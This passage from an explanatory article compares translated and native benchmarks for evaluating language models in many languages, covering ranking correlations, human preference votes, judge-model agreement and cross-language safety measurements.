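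Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.89 means that almost 95% of the 406 pairs among the 29 models are in the same order on Skolprov and Swedish MMLU. For SwedishFacts, the figure is about 75%.

Most of these values are high, but that does not show that the tests measure the same thing, because a very large model beats a very small one on almost any test. A Swedish spelling test and a Swedish medical exam might rank the 29 models in much the same order, even though one could not replace the other.

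### What the translated score adds

Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether a model's translated MMLU score helps predict its native score once its size and command of the language are known. They measured command of the language with Belebele, a reading comprehension test available in all five languages. For each native test, they fitted one formula that predicts the score from the logarithm of model size and the Belebele score, and another that also uses the translated MMLU score.

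The measure of success is R², the share of the variation between models that a formula explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here y_i is the native score of model i, ŷ_i is the formula's prediction, and ȳ is the average native score. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the formula does no better than predicting the average for every model. ΔR² is the increase in R² from adding the translated score. The table also shows this increase as a share of the variation that size and reading left unexplained.

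| Native test | R² from size and reading | R² with translated MMLU | ΔR² | Share of the remainder explained (%) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.984 | 0.128 | 89 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 0.890 | 0.965 | 0.076 | 69 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.975 | 0.041 | 62 | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.024 | 53 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 0.818 | 0.877 | 0.059 | 32 | Marginal |
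| DanishCitizenTest | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.009 | 18 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 0.035 | 5 | None |

For Skolprov, size and reading leave 14.4% of the variation unexplained, and adding the translated score reduces this to 1.6%. The 95% interval for ΔR² is wide (0.038 to 0.253) because 29 models are few for this kind of analysis.

For SwedishFacts, the gain is not significant (p = 0.242). A useless predictor would produce a gain at least this large about a quarter of the time. ΔR² can mislead by itself, because it is larger for SwedishFacts than for Exam-ET, but SwedishFacts had much more variation left to explain. Adding a predictor never lowers R² on the data used to fit the formula. With 29 models, even a column of random numbers would explain about 4% of the remaining variation on average, compared with 5% for the translated score.

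A result counts as robust only if it stays significant whichever one of the 17 model families is removed. The Danish result loses significance without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models, and the Estonian INCLUDE result loses it without Qwen. The researchers also repeated the analysis with each model's English MMLU score as a third control. The translated score still added significant information beyond the English score in every comparison except SwedishFacts.

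Translated MMLU can be a useful guide to a local test even when it adds little to the other predictors. Model size and reading scores already explain 95% of the variation on the Danish citizenship test, which leaves little for any other score to explain. Ranking models by Danish MMLU would get most of the order right, although only three of the top five models would be the same. On SwedishFacts, however, all three predictors together explain only 39% of the variation.

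### Local content and answer format

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translated MMLU works best when it covers similar material to the native test. Well over half of the Skolprov questions come from licensing exams for physicians, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. MMLU also has medical subjects, but it has no counterpart to questions about Swedish personalities. Both comparisons use the same Swedish version of MMLU, so poor translation cannot explain the difference between the two Swedish results.

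However, SwedishFacts is also the only test in the study in which models write their own answers. All the others, including MMLU, are multiple choice. Recalling a name is a different task from recognising it among several options, and the researchers say they cannot fully separate the effect of question format from the effect of local content. Asking the same Swedish questions in multiple-choice form would help to separate the two.

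The other comparisons support only a loose link between a test's local content and how informative translated MMLU is about it. Translated MMLU was much more informative about the Norwegian quiz, where 86% of the questions are culturally specific, than about the Estonian part of INCLUDE, where 17% are. The Estonian scores are noisy because they rest on only 224 questions, which may explain the weaker result there. Across the six multiple-choice comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant trend. They also tested only five European languages and one translation service.

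### High correlations between English and Japanese scores

An earlier study shows that scores on translated tests can closely match scores on the originals even when the tests don't measure local knowledge. In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) ran 35 base models, which had no alignment training, on 19 tests in English and Japanese. The Pearson correlation between the models' English and Japanese scores was 0.91 for MMLU, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for programming. The researchers concluded that a model does not need Japanese training text to improve at these tasks.

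All three Japanese tests are translations of the English ones, so each pair tests the same knowledge. None of them was written to test knowledge of Japan, so a model that knows little about the country loses hardly any points. Correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, the correlation would still be 1.

The range of models also affects the correlation. On the Japanese arithmetic test, scores had a standard deviation of 24.6 points across models, while the sampling error from using only 250 questions was about 3 points. This error barely affects a ranking of very weak and very strong models, but it could easily change the order of models that are only a few points apart. A correlation of 0.94 across all 35 models therefore does not mean that the translated test can pick the better of two models with similar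 scores.

Saito and colleagues also used tests written in Japanese. One of them, NIILC, is based on Japanese Wikipedia and includes questions about Japanese history, geography and notable people. Scores on NIILC correlated negatively with scores on most of the English tests. The choice of models is a more likely reason than English skill making a model worse at questions about Japan, because the study included fairly small models trained mainly on Japanese text and larger ones trained mainly on English.

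The researchers then looked for common factors behind the 19 scores. A general factor explained 65% of the variation, and a separate factor tied to knowledge of Japan and translation into Japanese explained 15%. Models scored higher on the general factor when their developers had used more computing power on English text, and higher on the Japanese factor when they had used more on Japanese text. The models are now old, but the finding fits the results for SwedishFacts, which were also only weakly related to general ability.

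### What remains after translation

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) drew 50 English questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in total, and had at least three people review each one. The reviewers judged by majority vote that 792 questions (28%) required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Such questions made up 68% of the humanities sample but only about 3% of the science and mathematics sample.

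These questions mostly require knowledge of the West. North America and Europe accounted for 84.9% of the regional labels (64.5% and 20.4%). Of the cultural labels, 86.5% were Western, 1.3% Latin American and 1.1% African. Nearly three quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

In one subject, Moral Scenarios, the model must judge actions by "moral standards in the US". A flawless Swahili translation still tests the model on what Americans consider wrong, but a Swahili speaker who asks for moral advice may want an answer based on other standards.

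Singh and colleagues also measured how much the translations needed correcting. They translated MMLU with Google Translate, and professionals in four languages and volunteers in eleven others reviewed samples. The reviewers made 7,565 edits, which changed 36.9% of the samples. The error rate is probably lower, because some edits only made the text more fluent.

In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) checked a collection of five English tests that DeepL had translated into 20 languages. The Swedish, Danish, Estonian and Lithuanian versions of MMLU in the study of 29 models come from this collection. Only 678 of the 280,840 translated MMLU questions had missing text. In HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, 3.3% of the questions had lost answer options in at least one language.

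Danish and Swedish translations had a median score of about 0.87 across the five tests, and Estonian about 0.77, on an automatic quality measure that runs from 0 to 1. A neural network produced these scores, so they are better for deciding which translations to review first than for judging how many are wrong. The check also found that the worked examples shown to models before each question in the science exam ARC mistakenly mixed easy and hard questions in every language except English. English scores on this test may therefore not be strictly comparable with the others.

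It is less clear how much the Western content affects rankings. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the full sample, then separately on the culturally specific questions and on the rest. Compared with the full-sample ranking, the models moved a total of 7.3 places per language on average on the culturally specific questions, and 3.7 on the rest. But the rest make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking was bound to be closer to the full one. The culturally specific set is also smaller, which makes its scores noisier.

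*Gold vs. Translation* used equal numbers of both kinds of question and found almost the same ranking on each (τ between 0.91 and 0.94). This is compatible with the poor result for SwedishFacts because the culturally specific questions in MMLU are mostly about the United States, and models strong in other subjects tend to know those answers too. Removing the American questions makes a translated test fairer in one respect, but it does not add questions about Sweden.

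### A model for European Portuguese

*AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model for European Portuguese whose developers tried to improve what translated tests leave out. They continued the pretraining of EuroLLM-9B on a mix that included 5.8 billion tokens from the Portuguese Web Archive, after removing Brazilian web addresses, and then aligned the model with SFT and DPO.

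The team tested AMALIA on translated benchmarks and on new ones written in Portugal. The native tests include national high-school exams, a set of 800 questions about the language called ALBA, and P3B3, which measures whether a model writes European rather than Brazilian Portuguese when asked to. These are some of the scores, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | MMLU (translated) | ARC (translated) | School exams (native) | ALBA (native) | P3B3 (native) |
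|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, after DPO | 58.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 | 43.6 | 95.9 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 52.7 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 38.5 | 70.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 57.1 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 38.7 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 75.8 | 66.7 | 31.3 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 87.4 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 18.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.0 | 86.9 | 81.3 | 51.1 | 88.3 |

EuroLLM and Apertus are AMALIA's closest peers because their developers also publish the training data and code. AMALIA was only 1.7 points ahead of Apertus on translated MMLU, but 12.7 points ahead on the school exams. Testing on MMLU alone would have missed most of AMALIA's lead.

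The advantage does not extend to all models of similar size. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, whose developers release the weights but not the training data, beat AMALIA on translated MMLU and also on the school exams and ALBA. AMALIA leads them most clearly in writing European Portuguese. Qwen3 answers questions on the Portuguese curriculum well but mostly writes in Brazilian Portuguese, scoring 82.8 on the exams and only 18.9 on P3B3.

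Across all 14 models in the report, counting AMALIA before and after DPO as two, the pattern is similar to the Swedish one. Kendall's τ between translated MMLU and each native test is 0.80 for the school exams, 0.47 for ALBA and 0.16 for P3B3. Translated MMLU therefore ranks models well on school subjects but very poorly on the variety of Portuguese they write. These values do not control for model size. The same team built AMALIA and the native tests, so the tests may favour the skills the team trained AMALIA for.

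AMALIA's safety tests all derive from English collections. The model gave unsafe or controversial answers to between 0.8% and 1.4% of the prompts, among the lowest rates of the models compared. Its DPO data included safety examples written for the Portuguese cultural context, but prompts translated from English are a poor test of whether those examples worked. These findings don't apply directly to Brazilian benchmarks, which have their own problems.

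### Scores by language for current models

Developers also rely on translated tests when they describe their newest models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results in 14 languages for four current Claude models, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table shows seven of the languages:

| Model | Spanish | Brazilian Portuguese | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
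|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The strongest model now performs almost as well in other languages as in English, even in Yoruba. The gap is much wider for Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the four, so a developer who chooses a smaller model to save money loses more performance in Yoruba than in Spanish.

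These figures come from Global MMLU, whose non-English questions are all translations. The 14 languages are those for which Singh and colleagues had professional translations or edits, which should limit errors, but the questions still have American content. A score of 99.4% in Brazilian Portuguese means that Fable 5.2 can answer questions on subjects such as US history almost as well in Portuguese as in English. It does not measure how much the model knows about Brazilian history, or whether it refuses harmful requests equally well in both languages.

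The smallest differences in the table may not be meaningful. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the total for any score. That is more than the gap between English and any other language for Fable 5.2. The models also ran at maximum reasoning effort, so the figures may not hold for users who choose a faster and cheaper setting.

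## Test scores compared with the judgement of speakers

A developer who wants to improve a model for Chinese or Basque speakers needs to know whether models with higher test scores also give answers that these speakers prefer. Researchers have checked this by comparing scores with people's votes. The result depends on the test and on how similar the models are.

### Chatbot Arena votes in five languages

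*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with tests in languages other than English. It found a mismatch between what researchers test and what people use models for. Of the papers, 23.5% focused on tasks in which the model writes text, while 66.5% focused on tasks such as classification. Wu, Wang and colleagues also had a model sort 10,000 real requests in each of six languages. Writing made up 30% to 45% of the requests and mathematics only 3% to 7%.

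They then compared the test rankings of 30 models with their rankings on Chatbot Arena. Users of this site see answers from two models to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating R, and the ratings predict how often users will prefer model A to model B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means that users prefer the leading model in about 64% of comparisons. The table shows Spearman's correlation between the two rankings for seven of the eight tests.

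| Test | Content | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Mathematics | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.798 | 0.711 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.818 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.547 | 0.613 | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.773 |
| Global MMLU | Academic knowledge | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.331 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
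| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.410 | 0.483 | 0.588 |
| XQuAD | Questions about a passage | 0.110 | – | 0.301 | 0.225 | 0.154 |

Scores on mathematics and science tests agreed best with the votes. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends little on language, so translation errors affect these tests less. But users rarely ask for mathematics, so most of their votes must be about other things. A more likely explanation is that models good at mathematics also tend to be good at other tasks, including writing in Chinese.

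For Chinese, the researchers added CMMLU, a native test drawn from Chinese exams. Its correlation with the votes was 0.682, compared with 0.473 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.487 for Global MMLU, which they describe as human-translated. They conclude that translated tests miss linguistic and cultural knowledge that affects people's judgements.

The result fits the weak link between Swedish MMLU and questions about Sweden, but other results in the same table limit what can be concluded from it. MGSM and ARC are also translations, and scores on both matched the Chinese votes better than CMMLU scores did. Machine translation can't explain why MMLU did so much worse than ARC, because both came from the same collection of Google translations. The subject of a test therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a translation. The correlations are also imprecise, since with 30 models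 a correlation of 0.68 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

### Two multilingual tests that follow English scores

A translated mathematics test is less useful for choosing between models of similar strength. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared two versions each of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, one that writes out its reasoning before answering and one that does not.

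The researchers tested the models on MT-AIME24, a set of translated competition mathematics problems, and on INCLUDE, a collection of exam questions from many countries. They correlated the scores with Chatbot Arena ratings and with an English test of the same skill. The last row gives the result for their own test, which uses translation.

| Test | Correlation with votes | Correlation with the English test |
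|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | −0.09 | 0.94 (AIME25, mathematics) |
| INCLUDE | −0.26 | 0.83 (MMLU-Pro, knowledge) |
| Round-trip translation | 0.94 | – |

They conclude that MT-AIME24 and INCLUDE measure reasoning and factual recall rather than command of a language. They sorted the mistakes of Qwen3's reasoning version by hand. In French, Russian and Thai, the model had understood every MT-AIME24 problem that it failed to solve. In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of its mistakes on INCLUDE came from missing facts. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

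INCLUDE can still be a useful test, because a model that doesn't know local law will give a bad answer to someone in Dhaka who asks about it, however good its Bengali is.

The correlations are weaker evidence than the analysis of mistakes, and Skorobogat and colleagues say the correlations should not stand alone as statistical tests. With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. Six of the 720 possible orders match at least this well, which gives the paper's p-value of 0.008. A correlation of −0.26 or lower would occur by chance about one time in three, so the data do not show that voters dislike models with high INCLUDE scores.

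The choice of models probably explains why the result for MT-AIME24 seems to contradict the high correlations that Wu and colleagues found for MGSM, another translated mathematics test. A range of models from weak to strong raises correlations by itself, so Skorobogat and colleagues chose models of the same tier. Much of the remaining difference in test scores was between the reasoning and non-reasoning versions. Reasoning raised scores on MT-AIME24 by more than 20 points but did little to raise a model's rating among voters.

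### How round-trip translation works

In the alternative test, a model translates an English text into another language and then back into English, and a judge model compares the two English texts. Nobody has to write a reference translation, and the judge only has to read English.

A model with weak Portuguese might translate the invented sentence "Ana barely caught the last train, so she didn't need a hotel" as "Ana quase pegou o último trem, então não precisou de hotel", which means that she almost caught it. The translation back into English is then "Ana almost caught the last train, so she didn't need a hotel." Even without knowing any Portuguese, the judge can see that Ana misses the train in this version.

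The judge starts from 100 points and deducts 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one, such as this change of meaning, and 25 for a critical one, such as invented content. The example therefore scores 95. A text needs at least 80 points to pass, so it can pass with four major errors but fails with one critical error.

Errors can also cancel out when a text is translated back. If a model translates "it's raining cats and dogs" word for word into Portuguese as "está chovendo gatos e cachorros", Brazilians will find the phrase odd. But a word-for-word translation back restores the English idiom, so the text gets a perfect score.

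Skorobogat and colleagues looked for such problems with 60 additional texts containing idioms, ambiguous words and shifts between formal and informal language. The models ranked much as they had on each category of the main test (ρ between 0.78 and 0.96). Stronger models often kept awkward phrasing when translating back instead of fixing it, which lets the judge notice it. But both sets of texts use round trips, so both could miss the same bad Portuguese even though their rankings agree.

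#### Results on longer chains of languages

The full benchmark, Lost in Translation (LiT), sends 200 texts through eight chains of four languages before translating them into English. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, passing on 97.0% of texts in the three high-resource chains and 59.2% in the two low-resource ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B dropped from 80.0% to 1.2%.

A low score on a chain of languages does not show which language caused the failure. Portuguese appears only in a chain with Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, so a low score there is almost no evidence of how well a model handles Portuguese. The support from voters is also limited to widely spoken languages, because the correlation of 0.94 comes from simple round trips through Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish.

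The paper also claims that reasoning often makes translation worse, especially for informal text, but its results suggest otherwise. The results table lists seven models both with and without reasoning, and five of them did better overall with it, by 6 to 17 points. On informal text, four did worse with reasoning and three did better, and the two largest changes were improvements.

### Translation quality as a guide to weak languages

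In January 2026, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* that translation quality is closely correlated with scores on multilingual tests. They had 14 models translate from English into many languages and take nine multilingual tests. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the median correlation was between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on which of three neural networks scored the translations. On Belebele, a reading test, the correlation across 115 languages was 0.94.

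This seems to conflict with the finding that two well-known multilingual tests do not measure command of a language. However, Issaka and colleagues compared the languages of one model at a time, while Skorobogat and colleagues compared models with each other. Both patterns can occur in the same data, as in this invented example:

| Language | Model A, translation | Model A, test | Model B, translation | Model B, test |
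|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 90 | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| Hindi | 80 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Swahili | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55 |

Within each model, test scores correlate perfectly with translation quality across languages (r = 1). But in every language, model A translates better and model B scores higher on the test, which could happen if B reasons better. A developer could use translation quality to find A's weak languages, but not to predict which model will score higher.

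The two papers therefore do not conflict and partly agree. In Phi-4, INCLUDE (a median of 0.62) and MGSM (0.72) had the weakest links to translation quality. Issaka and colleagues likewise recommend translation only as a first check, before testing the specific task.

A translation check could be valuable because translation datasets cover about 200 languages, while fewer than 30 have a comprehensive set of tests that are not machine translations. The correlations do not show that good translation causes good test results, since a language's share of the training text probably affects both, and some of them rest on as few as three languages. The study used no votes from speakers, so it cannot show whether they prefer the answers of a model that translates well.

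### Basque speakers' votes

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, set up their own arena for Basque, which has about a thousandth as much text in Common Crawl as English. Over 14 days, about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes on pairs of answers, judging content and language separately. Most of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained on different combinations of Basque text, English instructions and Basque translations of those instructions.

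Average scores on the Basque tests correlated strongly with the votes, with ρ above 0.80 for content, language and overall quality. The correlation was especially strong for tests originally written in Basque, such as EusExams and EusTrivia. Average scores on the English tests correlated positively but not significantly with the votes, and average scores on the Spanish tests did not correlate with them. Some individual English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations, because training that improved a model's Basque often made its English and Spanish worse.

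One English test was an exception. The English version of BertaQA's questions about the Basque Country matched the votes about as well as the Basque version did. As in the Chinese comparison, a test's subject seems to matter as well as its language. Sainz and colleagues suggest that users asked similar questions about local culture in the arena.

High correlations were easier to reach because most of the models were built from the same original and differed mainly in how they had learned Basque. Many tests of Basque would probably rank such models much as the voters did. Test scores and votes disagreed in some other comparisons. For models built on the alignment-trained Llama, adding instructions to the Basque text raised the arena rating by nearly 100 points but hardly changed the test scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on all nine tests in the main results table, yet voters preferred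 GPT-4o (1,188 points against 1,153).

The study also includes a small safety test. Two 8B models were trained on the same Basque text and English instructions. The one that started from the alignment-trained Llama gave unsafe answers to 24% of unsafe Basque requests, compared with 44% for the one that started from the pretrained Llama. Alignment training in other languages therefore seems to have protected Basque users to some extent. The difference is probably only about five answers, because every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests that there were only 25 unsafe prompts.

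### How closely judge models agree with people

Collecting thousands of votes is slow and expensive, so many studies use judge models instead. To find out whether a judge is reliable, researchers compare its verdicts with those of human graders. A simple percentage of agreement can look better than it is, because two graders who accept almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

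$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a judge and a human each accept 80% of answers, they would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.69.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews such measurements, including a 2024 study in which GPT-4's average agreement with human graders was κ = 0.49 when it chose the better of two answers and κ = 0.31 when it scored single answers. Agreement in the comparisons was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Yet the model rankings based on GPT-4's comparisons were fairly close to those based on human comparisons (τ = 0.76).

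Both results can be true because a judge's mistakes partly cancel out when it grades many answers from every model in the same language. But they distort a comparison between languages if the judge is stricter in one than in another. Some of the studies in the review never compared their judge's grades with people's.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) measured how consistent judge models are across languages, which does not require human graders. Across five models and 25 languages, the average kappa was about 0.3, and consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor training on multilingual data directly improved consistency. An inconsistent judge must be wrong in at least one language, though a consistent judge could still be wrong in all of them.

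### The safety institutes' joint test

Government safety institutes have compared a judge model's safety judgements with those of people. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduces a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

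Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and the institutes' human annotators checked its judgements.

The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. If both accepted about 80% of the Japanese answers, their 81.1% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.41.

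This order does not follow the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. Differences in the tests may partly explain this. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English test that included them, and the Cantonese test left them out. Each institute also annotated its own languages, usually with only a few people, so some annotators may have been stricter than others.

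The judge and the annotators disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the annotator thought it encouraged the test.

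The standard for human verdicts can also vary with local law. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired in Canada, so a prompt about copying the poem no longer tested whether a model respects copyright there.

According to the human labels, both models were usually somewhat less safe outside English, with gaps of up to about 10 to 15 percentage points. Safety was weakest on jailbreaks, the category where the judge was also least reliable. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to jailbreaks only about half the time. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the differences between English and non-English verdicts to real differences in the answers rather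 than to the annotators' subjectivity.

### How a biased judge hides or creates a safety gap

A judge that misses harmful answers lowers the measured attack success rate, and one that flags harmless answers raises it. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. The measured rate is

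$$m = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

The next table applies this to English and two invented languages, X and Y.

| Language | Truly harmful, p (%) | Harmful answers caught, s (%) | Harmless answers flagged, f (%) | Measured rate, m (%) | Disagreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 90 | 2 | 10.8 | 2.8 |
| X | 20 | 40 | 2 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Y | 10 | 90 | 15 | 22.5 | 14.5 |

The judge's scores miss a real gap in X, perhaps because many harmful answers in X begin with a warning. They also show a gap in Y that does not exist.

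Yet the judge disagrees with people about equally often in Japanese and English, so the overall disagreement rates from the joint test cannot show how much a judge's verdicts would distort a comparison between the two languages. The frequent mistake with warnings suggests that this judge was more likely to miss real failures than to report false ones.

If people have graded enough answers to estimate s and f in each language, researchers can correct the measured rate:

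$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

For X, this gives (9.6 − 2)/(40 − 2), or 20%, which is the true rate. The correction can't be applied to RefusEU, which reports no human check of its automatic grades. The correction also needs more human grading than one might expect. If 10% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 contains only about ten harmful ones. If the judge catches four of them, the 95% interval for s runs from about 12% to 74%.

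## Brazilian Portuguese tests that do not track training

Besides using votes from speakers, researchers can check a test by running it repeatedly on the same model while it trains. If more training improves the model's Portuguese, a useful test's score should rise. If the score does not rise, the test may be too noisy or too hard to show the improvement, or it may depend on something that the training does not improve.

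In *Tucano*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2024) checked whether scores on 14 tests, including most of those commonly used for Portuguese, rose with training. Scores on only four did so reliably.

### Four models and fourteen tests

Tucano is a family of small models with 160 million, 630 million, 1.1 billion and 2.4 billion parameters. Corrêa and colleagues trained them from scratch on GigaVerbo, a collection of Portuguese web pages, blogs, legal documents and other texts that contained 129 billion tokens after filtering. Each model was trained on between 169 and 515 billion tokens, and the largest went through the collection four times.

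The researchers saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 10.5 billion tokens and ran the tests on it. This gave about 16 sets of scores for the smallest model and 49 for the largest. Failed training cannot explain flat test scores, because the models became steadily better at predicting 60,000 texts held back from training, and the larger models improved more.

Ten of the tests were created in Portuguese, and the other four are machine translations from English. Nine of the Portuguese tests come from a suite that Garcia assembled in 2024 for the Open Portuguese LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In this suite, a model sees between 3 and 25 solved examples and then writes its answer to a new question. *Tucano* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study in the journal *Patterns*, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo translated ARC, HellaSwag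 and TruthfulQA, and Google Translate translated LAMBADA.

For each test and model, the researchers calculated Pearson's correlation between the score at a checkpoint and the number of tokens the model had processed by then:

| Test | What the model must do | Origin | 160M | 630M | 1.1B | 2.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALAME-PT | Predict the last word of a passage | Native | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
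| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | Translated | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | Translated | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| ARC | Answer a school science question | Translated | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| TruthfulQA | Answer a question that invites a common misconception | Translated | −0.16 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
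| ENEM | Answer questions from the national school-leaving exam | Native | 0.10 | −0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| BLUEX | Answer questions from university entrance exams | Native | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| OAB | Answer questions from the bar exam | Native | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ASSIN2 RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Native | −0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| ASSIN2 STS | Rate how similar two sentences are | Native | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.81 | −0.50 |
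| FAQUAD NLI | Decide whether a text answers a question | Native | −0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| HateBR | Decide whether a comment is offensive | Native | −0.56 | 0.65 | 0.48 | −0.36 |
| PT Hate Speech | Decide whether a tweet contains hate speech | Native | −0.75 | −0.15 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| TweetSentBR | Decide whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral | Native | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

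Corrêa and colleagues looked for tests whose scores had a correlation above 0.6 with training in all four models. CALAME-PT, LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC met this threshold. The last three are translations, and CALAME-PT was the only one of the ten native tests to meet it. Native tests may better measure what Brazilians want from a model, but a test is not informative about a small model just because it was written in Brazilian Portuguese.

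Scores on the bar exam stayed flat even though the training data included 1.3 billion tokens of legislation, court rulings and legal articles, which the models saw four times. None of the exam's four correlations differs clearly from zero, but all are positive, which would fit a very slow rise.

On HateBR, the 160-million-parameter model and the largest model got worse during training, while the two sizes in between got better. By the end, the largest model scored below random guessing. This may be partly due to the scoring method, macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for offensive and harmless comments. If half the comments are offensive, random guessing scores about 50%, but a model that gives every comment the same label scores only 33%. A small model that drifts towards always giving the same answer can therefore lose many points without getting any worse at recognising insults.

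Individual correlations in the table are not very reliable. If the 16 checkpoints were independent, a correlation beyond ±0.5 would occur by chance about once in 20 tries. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so such values occur by chance more often.

A score can also correlate highly with training yet rise only a little. ARC passed the correlation check, but the largest model finished at only 30.4%, where random guessing scores 25%. The 1.1-billion-parameter model finished with the same score after half as much training.

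### Written answers and likelihood scoring

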